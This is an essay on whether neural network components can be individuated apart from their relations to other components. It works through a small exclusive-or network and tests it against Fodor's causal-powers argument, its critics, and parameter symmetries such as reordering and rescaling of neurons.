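# Whether neural network components can be individuated independently of their relations to other components

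## What it means to individuate a component of a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations, each of which feeds into others. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network (billions of them, in a large language model) until the outputs are good enough. Because they don't write the calculations themselves, anyone who wants to know how the finished network works has to take it apart afterwards. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability do this by picking out parts, such as a single neuron or a group of connected neurons, and trying to establish what each part does. A *component* is any part of a network that someone proposes as a unit of analysis.

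To *individuate* a component is to say which thing it is, what kind of thing it is, and where it ends. It is unclear how much of this we can do by examining the component alone. A neuron has its own parameters, which researchers can read in isolation. But it also receives inputs from other parts of the network and passes on its output, and what it is may depend on those connections, much as being an uncle depends on someone else having a child. If a component keeps its identity whatever surrounds it, researchers can study components one at a time and apply their findings to other networks. Otherwise, a description of a component applies only where the surrounding arrangement is the same.

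Neurons, parameters and attention heads are easy to pick out, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that they often don't correspond to any clear function, so researchers have turned to more abstract or more distributed parts. The more abstract a part is, the less researchers can assume about where its boundaries lie.

### Neurons, layers, directions and attention heads

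The basic calculating element is the *neuron*, which textbooks also call a unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe its work in three steps. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the *weight* for that input. It adds up the results, together with one further number, the *bias*. Then it applies a fixed function f to the total:

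z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

a = f(z)

The result, a, is the neuron's *activation*. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the textbook's example, a neuron has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, so with a ReLU the activation is also 0.87. With a bias of −1, the total would be −0.63 and the activation would be zero. The bias thus helps to set how much input a neuron needs before its activation rises above zero.

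Neurons are arranged in *layers*. In the simplest design, each neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before, and nothing flows backwards. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A layer's activations on a given input form a list of numbers, or vector, and a *direction* is a fixed pattern across that list. If a layer of three neurons has the activations (0.2, 0, 1.1), we can measure how strongly the pattern (1, 0, 1) shows up in them by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 1.3. The pattern (0, 1, 0) picks out only the middle neuron, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction.

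Most current language models are transformers, which contain *attention heads* as well as ordinary blocks of neurons. A transformer keeps one vector for every position in a text (roughly, for every word), and each layer adds something to these vectors. The blocks of neurons work on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" for each position and compares it with a "key" for each position it can draw on. It then mixes information from those positions, giving more weight to better matches, and adds the mixture to the vector at the query's position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues 2026), says that attention heads usually route and combine information across positions, while the blocks of neurons often transform it or retrieve facts.

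Researchers in this literature often *ablate* a component, which means they switch it off, or fix its activation at a chosen value, and run the network again. If the network then fails at something it could do before, the component had some part in it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that an ablation supports only a claim about what that particular edit does to behaviour on the prompts the researchers tried. It does not establish that the behaviour comes from that component alone.

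### Two senses of "feature", and what a circuit is

The word "feature" causes more confusion than any of these, because researchers use it both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's blog post, finds both uses in two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", which puts features inside the network. But they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which puts features in the input image. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly meant properties of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but they also described features as directions in a network's activations.

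Philosophers remove the ambiguity in "feature" by distinguishing the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what that state represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. In an image classifier, a direction in some layer might be the vehicle and fur the content. It is simplest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, an internal pattern that someone takes to stand for a property of the input, and to call the property itself a "property of the input".

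The distinction between vehicles and contents matters for individuation because the two need not correspond one to one. Two neurons might both respond to fur, in which case there are two vehicles and one content. A single neuron may also respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which many researchers attribute to *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. In such cases, counting contents gives a different total from counting neurons, and neither total determines how many components there are.

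Even researchers who agree that features are internal define them differently. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace of a layer's activations, meaning a direction or a set of directions taken together, and showing that it means anything requires separate evidence. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. If someone alters a network's later layers so that a certain direction no longer affects anything, that direction is still a feature under the first definition but not under the second, even though every activation in its own layer is unchanged. The choice of definition therefore settles part of the question of whether features depend on their relations to other components, before anyone runs an experiment. Joshi and colleagues complain more generally that "mechanism",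 "feature" and "circuit" refer to different things in different papers, which makes results hard to compare.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its proposers, carries out one task. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and arrows in a diagram of the whole network. The nodes can be large (a whole attention layer) or small (one feature). A well-known example is a pair of attention heads that together pick up a pattern from the prompt and continue it. Since the arrows are part of the circuit, what a circuit is depends partly on relations among its components. Whether it also depends on relations to the rest of the network is a separate question.

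### Four questions about a component

"Which component is this?" can mean several things, and it helps to take them separately.

Individuating a component can mean establishing its *numerical identity*, or which one it is. Two coins from the same mint may be alike in every measurable respect and still be two coins. Likewise, a layer may contain two neurons with the same weights and bias, and someone who reports a finding about one of them needs a way to say which. In practice, they give its address, which consists of its layer and its index within that layer. An address is a relation to the rest of the network, though perhaps only a bookkeeping one.

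Individuating a component can also mean saying what *kind* of component it is. Calling something a curve detector, or an attention head that copies earlier words, puts it in a class, which requires a criterion for membership. That criterion could concern the component's own weights, the inputs that activate it, its effect on the output, or some combination.

Individuating a component also requires deciding its *boundary*, or where it stops. This is not trivial even for a neuron. In the formula above, the bias is a term that belongs to the neuron. Jurafsky and Martin also draw it as a weight on a connection from an extra unit whose value is always +1. The arithmetic is the same, but in the drawing the bias is a link to something outside the neuron. The weights raise a similar difficulty, since each sits on a connection between two neurons and one could assign it to either, both, or neither.

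Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct way to divide a network into components. In biology, a neuron firing is a single activity at one level of description and, at a lower level, a mechanism of ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real than the other, and in their view researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. If they are right, a component's boundary depends on a researcher's purpose, which is different from depending on the neighbouring components.

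Finally, *re-identification* is the task of deciding whether a component in one copy of a network is the same as a component in another. The copies may come from training the network twice from different random starting points, or from saving it at intervals during training. Elhage and colleagues wrote that curve detectors turn up reliably across sufficiently sophisticated vision models. They meant that the same kind of component recurs, since a neuron in one model cannot be numerically identical to a neuron in another. The case is harder within a single training run. A component's position in its layer stays the same throughout, but training may replace every number stored there. Researchers can therefore track either the position or the function, and the two methods may pick out different components.

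A component could be independent of its relations on one of these questions and dependent on them on another. For example, a neuron's own formula might be enough to determine what kind it is, even if we need the order of the neurons in its layer to say which one it is. Or we might easily pick out a neuron but have to trace where its output goes to learn what kind it is. An argument that establishes dependence in one respect does not necessarily establish it in the others.

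### The duplicate test

Philosophers usually distinguish a thing's *intrinsic* properties from its extrinsic, or *relational*, ones by considering an exact duplicate of it in different surroundings. The duplicate must have all the intrinsic properties of the original, but its relational properties can differ because its surroundings do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) takes this test from David Lewis. For example, a bag of flour on Earth and its exact duplicate on the Moon have the same mass, but the duplicate weighs about a sixth as much, because weight depends on the pull of a nearby body as well as on mass.

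The test bears on how science classifies things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that science must classify things by what they can bring about, and that for mental states this depends on what is inside the head. The test is also unusually easy to apply to neural networks, since a researcher can make a duplicate by copying a neuron's weights and bias into another network and then see what carries over.

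For the present question, a property is relational if a thing has it because of how it relates to something outside itself. Relations among a thing's own parts can be intrinsic to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of having longer legs than arms. This property depends on how a person's limbs compare, but an exact duplicate of that person would have it too.

The duplicate test works poorly for numerical identity. The 2012 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of being Obama. A perfect duplicate of Obama would not be Obama, so being Obama is not an intrinsic property by this test. Yet many philosophers hold that he is Obama in virtue of how he himself is, and Lewis also explained "intrinsic" in those terms. The same problem arises for being a particular neuron. If intrinsic properties fix kinds, duplicates share a kind but are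 still numerically distinct, so the test is more useful for classifying components than for identifying a particular one.

The result also depends on where one draws the boundary, because a relation to something outside a narrow boundary can be a relation between parts within a wider one. Lewis allowed for this when he wrote that a statement about a thing's extrinsic properties may be about "some larger whole which includes that thing as part". For example, being married is relational for each spouse, but the fact that they are married to each other seems to be about the couple.

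### A network that computes exclusive-or

A very small network can illustrate these distinctions. *Exclusive-or* is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that it cannot be computed by a single neuron that outputs 1 for inputs on one side of a straight line and 0 for inputs on the other, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

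Two hidden neurons solve the problem. Jurafsky and Martin give the following solution, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the hidden neurons h1 and h2 are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

(The textbook also applies a ReLU to the output, which makes no difference because none of the four outputs is negative.) The neuron h1 outputs the number of inputs that are 1. The neuron h2 outputs zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case the weight of −2 on its connection to the output cancels the count from h1. The table gives all four cases, along with two variations on the network.

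| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output, h1 − 2·h2 | Output with the weight −2 changed to −1 | Output with h2 ablated (set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The whole network computes exclusive-or, although neither hidden neuron does. Any exact duplicate of the network would also compute it, wherever it was placed, so giving 0 when both inputs are 1 is an intrinsic property of the network. The corresponding property of h2, bringing the output down to 0 in that case, is relational because it depends on the outgoing weight and on the 2 that arrives from h1. One can also treat h2 and its outgoing weight as a single component. This pair contributes −2 whenever x1 and x2 are both 1, and a duplicate of it would do the same in any network that fed it the same inputs. The effect of that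 −2 on the sum would still depend on the other terms.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports on networks of this size, with two ReLU neurons trained on exclusive-or, but with inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. The paper describes each hidden neuron partly by the angle and position of the line in input space where its activation switches on. In the network above, the line for h1 passes through (0, 0), and the line for h2 runs parallel to it through (0, 1) and (1, 0). A neuron's incoming weights and bias are enough to determine its line.

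Changing the outgoing weight of h2 from −2 to −1, and nothing else, raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 1, as the sixth column of the table shows. The network then computes ordinary "or" instead of exclusive-or. But h2 itself has the same incoming weights, bias, line and activation on each of the four inputs as before. Is it still the same component?

In one respect h2 is plainly the same component, since it is the same entry in the same layer. One could also argue that h2 itself has not changed at all. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, although nothing need have happened in her at that moment. The philosopher Peter Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change, in which what one can truly say about a thing changes but the thing itself does not. Perhaps h2 has changed only in this sense, but that assumes the outgoing weight lies outside h2. Anyone who counts the weight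 as part of h2 will say that h2 has really changed.

Ablating h2 also has a different effect in the altered network. Setting h2 to zero changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 in the original network, but from 1 to 2 in the altered one. If any output above one half counts as "yes", the ablation turns a correct "no" into a wrong "yes" in the original network and changes no answers in the altered one. A researcher who classified components by the answers that depend on them would therefore call h2 indispensable in the original network and unnecessary in the altered one.

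When inputs are limited to 0 and 1, h2 activates only if both are 1. This is true in both networks, so classifying h2 by what activates it seems to give a more consistent result. But with inputs of 2 and 0, h2's activation is also 1, even though only one input is on. The formula ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) holds in all these cases. Whether h2 can be individuated independently of its relations to other components depends on whether the formula specifies what h2 is or only how it calculates.

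## The argument that science must classify by intrinsic properties

Fodor's argument that science must classify things by what they can bring about comes from a dispute about minds. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Suppose that someone on Earth has a duplicate there who is physically identical, ignoring the water in their bodies. When they say "water is wet", the person on Earth seems to express a belief about H2O and the duplicate a belief about XYZ, although nothing inside them differs.

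*Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan, 1991) summarises a social version of the case, invented by Tyler Burge. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, because he doesn't know that arthritis affects only the joints. His duplicate lives in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for a disease of the long bones of the legs. The two men would express their beliefs in the same words, but the first man's belief is false and his duplicate's is true, so they seem to be different beliefs. Burge concluded that the nature of most mental states that represent something depends on more than the individual's own body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* calls this view anti-individualism.

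Fodor accepted that common sense separates the beliefs of such duplicates, but he argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a scientific psychology must put the duplicates in the same category. Philosophers call this position *individualism*. It holds that a person's psychological states *supervene* on that person's intrinsic physical state, which means that two people cannot differ psychologically without also differing physically.

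### The argument in six steps

Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, breaks Fodor's reasoning into numbered steps and calls it the argument from causal powers. A thing's *causal powers* are what it can bring about, whether or not it ever does. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. Sciences must individuate the things and properties they classify by their causal powers.
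2. Cognitive psychology aims to be a science that identifies mental causes and generalises about them.
3. So cognitive psychology must individuate a person's behaviour, and its mental causes, by that person's causal powers.
4. A thing's intrinsic physical properties fix its causal powers.
5. So a person's intrinsic physical properties must fix whatever causes of behaviour cognitive psychology uses as categories.
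6. So cognitive psychology should concern itself only with states and processes that the person's intrinsic physical properties fix.

The argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 4, neither of which is about minds. If both are true, geologists, biologists and anyone who studies neural networks must also classify by intrinsic properties. Wilson calls this general claim "global individualism".

Fodor supported the first premise with a deliberately silly example, in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle when his dime is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning over the dime converts every particle from one kind to the other. He thought a physics that took these categories seriously would be "mad", because being an H-particle has no effect on what a particle can do. In his view, a psychologist who classifies the two thinkers differently because of the liquid in their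 lakes makes the same mistake.

Fodor argued that the two thinkers have the same causal powers, even though one gets H2O by asking for water and the other gets XYZ. He held that we must compare causal powers across contexts. Two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in the same circumstances, for all circumstances that the laws of nature allow. The two thinkers meet this test because, if they changed places, each would get the liquid the other now gets.

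### Whether sciences classify by causal powers

Fodor also gave a more general reason for the first premise. Scientists want causal explanations, and causal generalisations hold of things because of their causal properties, so scientists need categories that group things with the same causal properties. Wilson accepts this but denies that it leads to the first premise, because "causal property" is a broader term than "causal power". A thing's causal powers concern what it can do, but its causal properties may also concern what caused it or how it is causally related to other things.

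Wilson's example is the category of victims of the Hiroshima bombing. People belong to it because of where they, or perhaps their parents, were at a certain time, not because of anything they can do. Yet there are true causal generalisations about victims, such as those about cancers and genetic diseases, and learning that a patient is a victim can help explain her condition.

This is an everyday category, but scientists also classify things by their causes. Burge responded to claims that science has stricter standards by looking at how scientists in various fields actually classify things, and his critics and allies have added examples. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed, as Egan points out. Epidemiologists group viral diseases together because viruses cause them, although the diseases have varied effects. Syphilis is the disease caused by one particular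 bacterium, and doctors use this cause to distinguish it from closely related diseases such as yaws.

Wilson discusses three further categories in more detail, starting with *taboo*, which anthropologists apply to practices as different as the cultures they study. Calling a practice a taboo places it within a society's network of moral and social practices, and the physical movements involved don't determine whether it belongs there.

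His second case is *criminal*. A person is a criminal if they have broken certain laws, so an exact duplicate who had broken none would not be one. Criminals might still have something internal in common, as the criminologist Cesare Lombroso believed when he attributed crime to inherited physical and mental traits. Wilson answers that such a theory, even if true, would explain why some people commit crimes, not what makes them criminals. He also denies that "criminal" must be an empty category like "witch" unless criminals share an inner cause, since different crimes can have different causes.

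The third case, *species*, is the most important because the category is central to biology. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a "reproductive community of populations", reproductively isolated from others and occupying a specific niche. On this definition, two organisms could be biochemically identical and still belong to different species, because their populations did not interbreed and had separate ancestries. In Egan's example, if animals just like pterodactyls evolved again from other ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species.

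Biologists use relational categories for causes as well as for the things they want to explain. A species is highly specialised if it relies on a narrow range of survival strategies compared with its competitors, and biologists explain some extinctions by saying that the species was highly specialised. This counts against a reply that a defender of Fodor could make, that scientists use relational categories for the things they want to explain but classify causes by their powers. Wilson separately discusses the harder question of whether the relation itself causes anything. He thinks the answer depends partly on disputed metaphysics, but that it becomes difficult to say "no" once we admit that relational categories work in causal explanations.

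These examples are good evidence against the first premise as a description of science. But the question about network components mainly concerns their present relations to other components, so taboos and ecological niches are closer parallels than syphilis and igneous rock, which are categories based on origin.

### Whether intrinsic properties fix causal powers

Fodor worded the fourth premise slightly differently: "Causal powers supervene on local micro-structure". Egan argues that this is false. Her first counterexample is a fundamental particle, which has no smaller parts and so no micro-structure for its powers to supervene on. This is a bigger problem for Fodor's wording than for Wilson's, because a particle without parts could still have intrinsic properties such as mass. Her examples from geology and biology are more damaging, because they involve things that scientists classify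 differently even though they have the same internal structure.

Fodor worried that classifying mental states by their surroundings makes mental causation mysterious. He could not see how the liquid in a lake could give a thought different causal powers without first changing the thinker's brain. Egan replies that it doesn't have to, because our classification of the thought can depend on the lake without the lake acting on the thought. She quotes Burge's remark that "Causation is local", which he combined with the view that individuation may depend on facts about the surroundings.

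She illustrates the difference with two physically identical answering machines. The manufacturer designed the first for single people, and its message begins "I love you". The second belongs to the Isle of View Hotel, and its message begins "Isle of View". The messages sound the same, but linguists would assign them different grammatical structures and meanings. It would be absurd to infer from this that the machines differ physically, or to insist that the messages must be of the same linguistic type because the machines are identical.

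Egan uses the machines against one of Fodor's arguments. Fodor argued that if we count the two thinkers' behaviour as different in kind, we must count their brain states as different in kind too, which nobody wants to do. Egan points out that this follows only if behaviour cannot differ in kind unless brain states do, which Fodor's opponents deny. She adds that, by the same standard, those opponents cannot infer that the thinkers' mental states differ merely from the claim that their behaviour does.

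Egan thinks the categories of H-particles and T-particles are flawed because they explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain. She sees nothing wrong in principle with their being relational. If she is right, the coin example gives us a reason to reject useless categories, and we have to find out whether a given relational category is useless by trying to explain something with it. Egan expects psychology to turn out individualistic, given what psychologists want to explain, but she denies that it has to.

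### Two senses of "causal power"

Wilson (1993), in *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism*, thinks the argument fails because Fodor uses "causal powers" in two senses. He illustrates the difference with an example from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. A key has the power to open any lock of a certain size and shape, and it keeps this power unless someone alters the key. It also has the power to open a particular door, which it loses if someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same.

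Wilson's *restricted* sense of "causal powers" covers only powers of the first sort. In this sense, the fourth premise is true because a duplicate of the key would open the same locks, but the first is false because scientists often classify things in other ways. The *extended* sense also covers the key's power to open this particular door, along with some of a thing's history and relations. The first premise may then be true, but the fourth is false because duplicates can differ in all these respects. The argument needs a single sense of "causal powers" that makes both premises true, and Wilson doesn't find one.

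The same ambiguity undermines a related argument about the nature of properties. According to the *causal theory of properties*, a property's identity depends on what it contributes to the causal powers of the things that have it. Being 12,000 miles from Melbourne contributes nothing, so it isn't a genuine property of anything. If science deals only with genuine properties, and all genuine properties are intrinsic, individualism follows. But Wilson sees no reason to accept that all genuine properties are intrinsic. Being unemployed and being a mother are relational properties, and each can help bring about effects in the right circumstances.

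Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, draws a similar distinction but is more sympathetic to Fodor. He thinks Fodor confuses the claim that scientists classify by causal powers with the claim that these powers supervene on local structure. Crawford is willing to assume the first claim but rejects the second. He describes Burge's example of two physically indistinguishable organs, one a heart and the other a pump for digestive waste. If we swapped the organs, each would do the other's job, so by Fodor's test they have the same causal powers and belong to the same kind. Burge objected that the test treats an organ's normal surroundings as just one context among many, when a biologist may have good reason to classify organs by what they do in those surroundings.

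For Crawford, the relations that matter to a science are the ones it has laws about. The Earth would follow the same path around an exact duplicate of the Sun, so astronomers need a category for planets but not one for planets of this particular star. He applies the same reasoning to Putnam's two thinkers. Both will drink anything that looks like water if they are thirsty, so the same psychological laws cover them. Crawford therefore agrees with Fodor that they belong to the same psychological kind, but he bases this on the shared laws rather than on their identical brains. Those laws would also cover people whose brains were quite different.

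### Whether relational categories are provisional

Fodor's defenders do better to concede that scientists use relational categories and argue that these are provisional, since scientists replace them with intrinsic ones as they learn more. The usual example is weight. Once physicists had separated an object's mass from the gravitational pull on it, they used mass to explain much of what they had explained by weight.

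Wilson shows how one might treat his own Hiroshima example in this way. Suppose that most victims of the bombing develop a certain cancer, and that those who have it differ from those who don't in something about their bodies now, such as a mutated gene. We could therefore reclassify people by the mutation and regard "victim" as a useful first approximation. This is partly right, because the past can affect a victim's cells now only through its present effects.

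But Wilson doubts that all relational categories work like weight. Weight divides into an intrinsic factor and an external one, and Newtonian mechanics uses both. A duplicate of the Earth that did not orbit a star would have all of the Earth's intrinsic properties, but it wouldn't be a planet. If we remove the orbit from the concept, we no longer have a concept of a planet. The concept of a species seems to resist division in the same way, and astronomers and biologists don't treat either concept as temporary. Wilson admits that he has no general argument against revising relational categories. He thinks we have to examine each science to see whether a particular revision would work.

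Fodor had foreseen the case of planets and allowed the category, because being a planet affects a thing's path, which affects what it can bump into and therefore its causal powers. Wilson answers with an objection from Robert Stalnaker. Individualism held that scientists classify things *by* their causal powers, but Fodor has weakened this to allow classification by whatever *affects* those powers. Surroundings affect what almost anything can do, so on the weaker view two duplicates in different places could belong to different kinds, which individualism was meant to rule out.

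In a 1991 paper, Fodor proposed a test for which relational properties are scientifically respectable. Under this test, a relational difference counts as a difference in causal powers only if its connection with its effects is not just a matter of what words mean. Being a planet passes the test, but having a sibling does not. Anyone who has a sibling has the power to have sons who are nephews, but only because of what "sibling" and "nephew" mean.

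Wilson replies with Fodor's own example of an imaginary disease that gives a rash to people who have siblings. If the disease existed, having a sibling would have an effect that did not follow from the meaning of "sibling", so the property would pass Fodor's test. Whether a relational property is fit for science therefore depends on what the world is like, and we cannot settle it in advance.

### Essentialism about natural kinds

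Some philosophers, called *essentialists* about natural kinds, reach a conclusion like Fodor's without relying on causal powers. Natural kinds are groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone recognizes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes the essentialist view, which Brian Ellis has defended, that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all and only its members have. Chemical elements are the best examples. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it is and however it got there. Philosophers of chemistry disagree about whether microscopic structure is also enough to individuate molecules.

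In *Naturalizing Kinds*, Khalidi objects that few scientific categories meet the essentialists' conditions. He takes essentialism to require that we can define a kind by intrinsic microphysical properties that its members could not have lacked. Biologists first used "vertebrate," for example, for animals with a spinal column. They later came to think that common descent was what mattered, and the group now includes some animals that have no vertebrae.

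Fish are another example. There are more than thirty thousand species, and Khalidi says no property belongs to all of them and to nothing else. Most breathe with gills and are cold-blooded, but lungfish breathe air through lungs and the bluefin tuna is warm-blooded. The category is still useful, because a biologist who knows that something is a fish can predict a good deal else about it.

Khalidi suggests looking instead for natural kinds among the categories that scientists find useful for explanation and prediction. A good category lets us use what we know about some members to infer things about others. He discusses Richard Boyd's theory that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism maintains the cluster. Interbreeding, for example, helps keep traits shared across a species. Khalidi thinks the theory fits some natural kinds but not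 all of them.

Essentialists can accept Khalidi's examples. They already hold that natural kinds are a small subset of scientific categories, so they can say that vertebrates and fish are useful groupings but not natural kinds. This keeps their theory consistent but limits how much it can guide scientists. If most successful categories in biology aren't natural kinds in the essentialists' sense, then researchers who study neural networks can also do without such kinds, at least until someone shows that their subject is more like chemistry than biology.

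### Moving the boundary from the organism to the component

Fodor and his critics were arguing about whole organisms, and none of these works applies the argument to the components of a neural network. The nearest precedent is a thought experiment by Martin Davies, which Crawford mentions in a footnote. Davies imagined switching intrinsically similar components between two information-processing systems, the "visex" and the "audex".

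The step greatly changes what the argument rules out. When the boundary is a person's skin, relations among the parts of the brain fall inside it, and as Crawford notes, an individualist has no objection to them. For example, Egan describes Brian Loar's proposal to individuate beliefs by how they interact with other beliefs, with stimuli and with behaviour. This makes each belief depend on its relations to others, but a physical duplicate of the believer would have beliefs disposed to interact in the same ways.

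The same is true of a whole network. In the small network that computes exclusive-or, the output is h1 − 2·h2. An exact duplicate of this network would contain a neuron that affected the output just as h2 does. Applied to the whole network, Fodor's argument therefore gives us no reason not to classify h2 by its effect on the output. The argument rules this out only if we apply it to h2 alone.

Wilson says in a note that he ignores the difference between the causal powers of a state and those of the individual who is in it, because his argument doesn't depend on it. The difference matters a great deal for components, because the whole network has the power to output 0 when both inputs are 1 and h2 alone does not.

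Suppose, then, that we count h2's incoming weights, bias and ReLU function as part of it. Its formula, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), determines its activation for every pair of inputs. Given 3 and 4, for instance, it outputs 6, and so would any duplicate of it in any network. Its capacity to respond this way is like the key's power to open locks of a certain shape.

The effect of h2 on the network's output is more like the key's power to open a particular door. It depends on the outgoing weight and the input from h1, neither of which is fixed within h2.

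If we swapped h2 from the original network with h2 from the version with an outgoing weight of −1, neither network would behave any differently. By Fodor's test, the two neurons therefore have the same causal powers in the restricted sense, so he would have to put them in the same kind. Someone who classified neurons as Burge classified the heart and the waste pump could still separate them, because one makes its network compute exclusive-or and the other does not.

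The fourth premise, in its restricted sense, is easier to accept for h2 than for any organism, since a single line of arithmetic gives its response to every input. The first premise is still the weak point, because it is true only if researchers who study networks classify components only by formulas like this one, and they don't. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature partly by its causal effect on what the network does. Burge and Wilson relied on the same kind of evidence from practice, but it is weaker here than in biology because interpretability is a young field whose researchers haven't yet agreed on what their main terms mean.

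We could perhaps treat relational descriptions of components as provisional, like descriptions of an object's weight. This looks promising in the exclusive-or network, where h2 contributes its activation multiplied by −2 to the output. That contribution divides into a local factor and an external one as neatly as an object's weight divides into its mass and the strength of gravity. The division is usually less clean in a deeper network, because a neuron's output passes through further neurons, and its effect depends on what else reaches them.

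Even a clean division would not be enough to justify revising how we classify neurons. Physicists kept the concept of mass because it appears in laws that hold for all sorts of objects. Someone would likewise have to show that neurons with the same formula have other important things in common from one network to another. Changing the outgoing weight from −2 to −1, meanwhile, explains why the network computes "or" instead of exclusive-or, so a category that takes account of this weight has some explanatory value, unlike the categories of H-particles and T-particles.

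Anyone who accepted the argument for components despite these objections would have to classify exact duplicates together in every case. They could not use neurons' outgoing weights, places in the network, or the effects of ablating them to put two duplicates in different kinds. Nor could they classify h2 as a neuron that activates only when both inputs are on, since that depends on the rest of the network sending it only 0s and 1s.

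Researchers who accepted the argument would still have to decide how similar two neurons must be to belong to the same kind. They could group h1 with h2 because each gives its two inputs equal weight, or separate the two because their biases differ.

They would also need to have decided which weights are part of a neuron. If the incoming weights aren't part of it, h2 is just a bias and a ReLU, which makes it an exact duplicate of every other ReLU neuron with a bias of −1. If the outgoing weight is part of it, changing that weight could change what kind of neuron h2 is.

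## What distinguishes one neuron from another

Without its incoming and outgoing weights, a neuron is only a bias and a function such as a ReLU. The neurons in a layer normally all apply the same function, so only the bias distinguishes them. In the exclusive-or network, the bias is 0 for h1 and −1 for h2.

Even this becomes a difference in connections if we draw each bias as a weight from Jurafsky and Martin's extra unit, here called x0, which always has the value 1:

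h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0·x0)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1·x0)

When the network is drawn this way, h1 and h2 both apply a ReLU to a sum, and they differ only in the strength of their connections. This is the strongest case for individuating neurons by their relations. On this view, a neuron is like a junction on a railway map, which differs from other junctions only in the lines that meet there.

Someone who counts incoming weights as part of a neuron can disagree, because the weight of −1 then belongs to h2 however we draw the network, and h2 still has its own formula. But some changes alter the formulas of a network's neurons without altering what the network computes, which makes it less clear how far a formula distinguishes one neuron from another.

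### Reordering and rescaling

A *parameter symmetry* is a change to a network's weights and biases that leaves its output the same for every input. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, count reordering the neurons of a layer among the most common and important kinds. In the exclusive-or network, we can store h2 first and h1 second, as long as each neuron keeps its weights. The output is then −2·h2 + h1, the same sum in a different order. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so this layer has 2 and a layer of ten has 3,628,800.

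The swap also changes the output neuron's list of incoming weights from (1, −2) to (−2, 1), although the neuron does exactly what it did before. Classifying it as a "neuron with weights of 1 and −2, in either order" would not capture what it does, because that kind would also include a neuron that computed h2 − 2·h1, which gives −3 when both of the network's inputs are 1. To say what a neuron beyond the first hidden layer does with its weights, we need to know which neuron each weight connects it to.

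*Rescaling* changes a neuron's formula more directly. Suppose we triple h2's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weight by three:

h2 = ReLU(3x1 + 3x2 − 3)

output = h1 − (2/3)·h2

When both inputs are 1, h2's activation is now 3 instead of 1, but it still contributes −2 to the output. This works because tripling the total that reaches a ReLU triples its result, as long as the total doesn't change sign. Functions that flatten out, such as tanh, don't have this property. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) classifies layers by the changes they permit. Tanh layers permit only reordering, ReLU layers also permit some weighted mixing, and purely linear layers permit any mixing that can be undone.

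Rescaling is a problem for classifying neurons by their causal powers in the restricted sense. The original and rescaled h2 respond differently to the same inputs, so they would belong to different kinds, even though the network behaves the same with either. By contrast, changing the outgoing weight from −2 to −1 changed what the network computed without changing h2's formula.

One solution is to treat formulas as equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor. The two versions of h2 share the line in input space where they switch on and the side on which they are active. But this solution leaves out the size of h2's contribution. Rescaling preserves that size only as the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight (1 × −2 in the original and 3 × −2/3 in the rescaled version), so a neuron defined without its outgoing weight doesn't include it.

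### Rotation and the privileged basis

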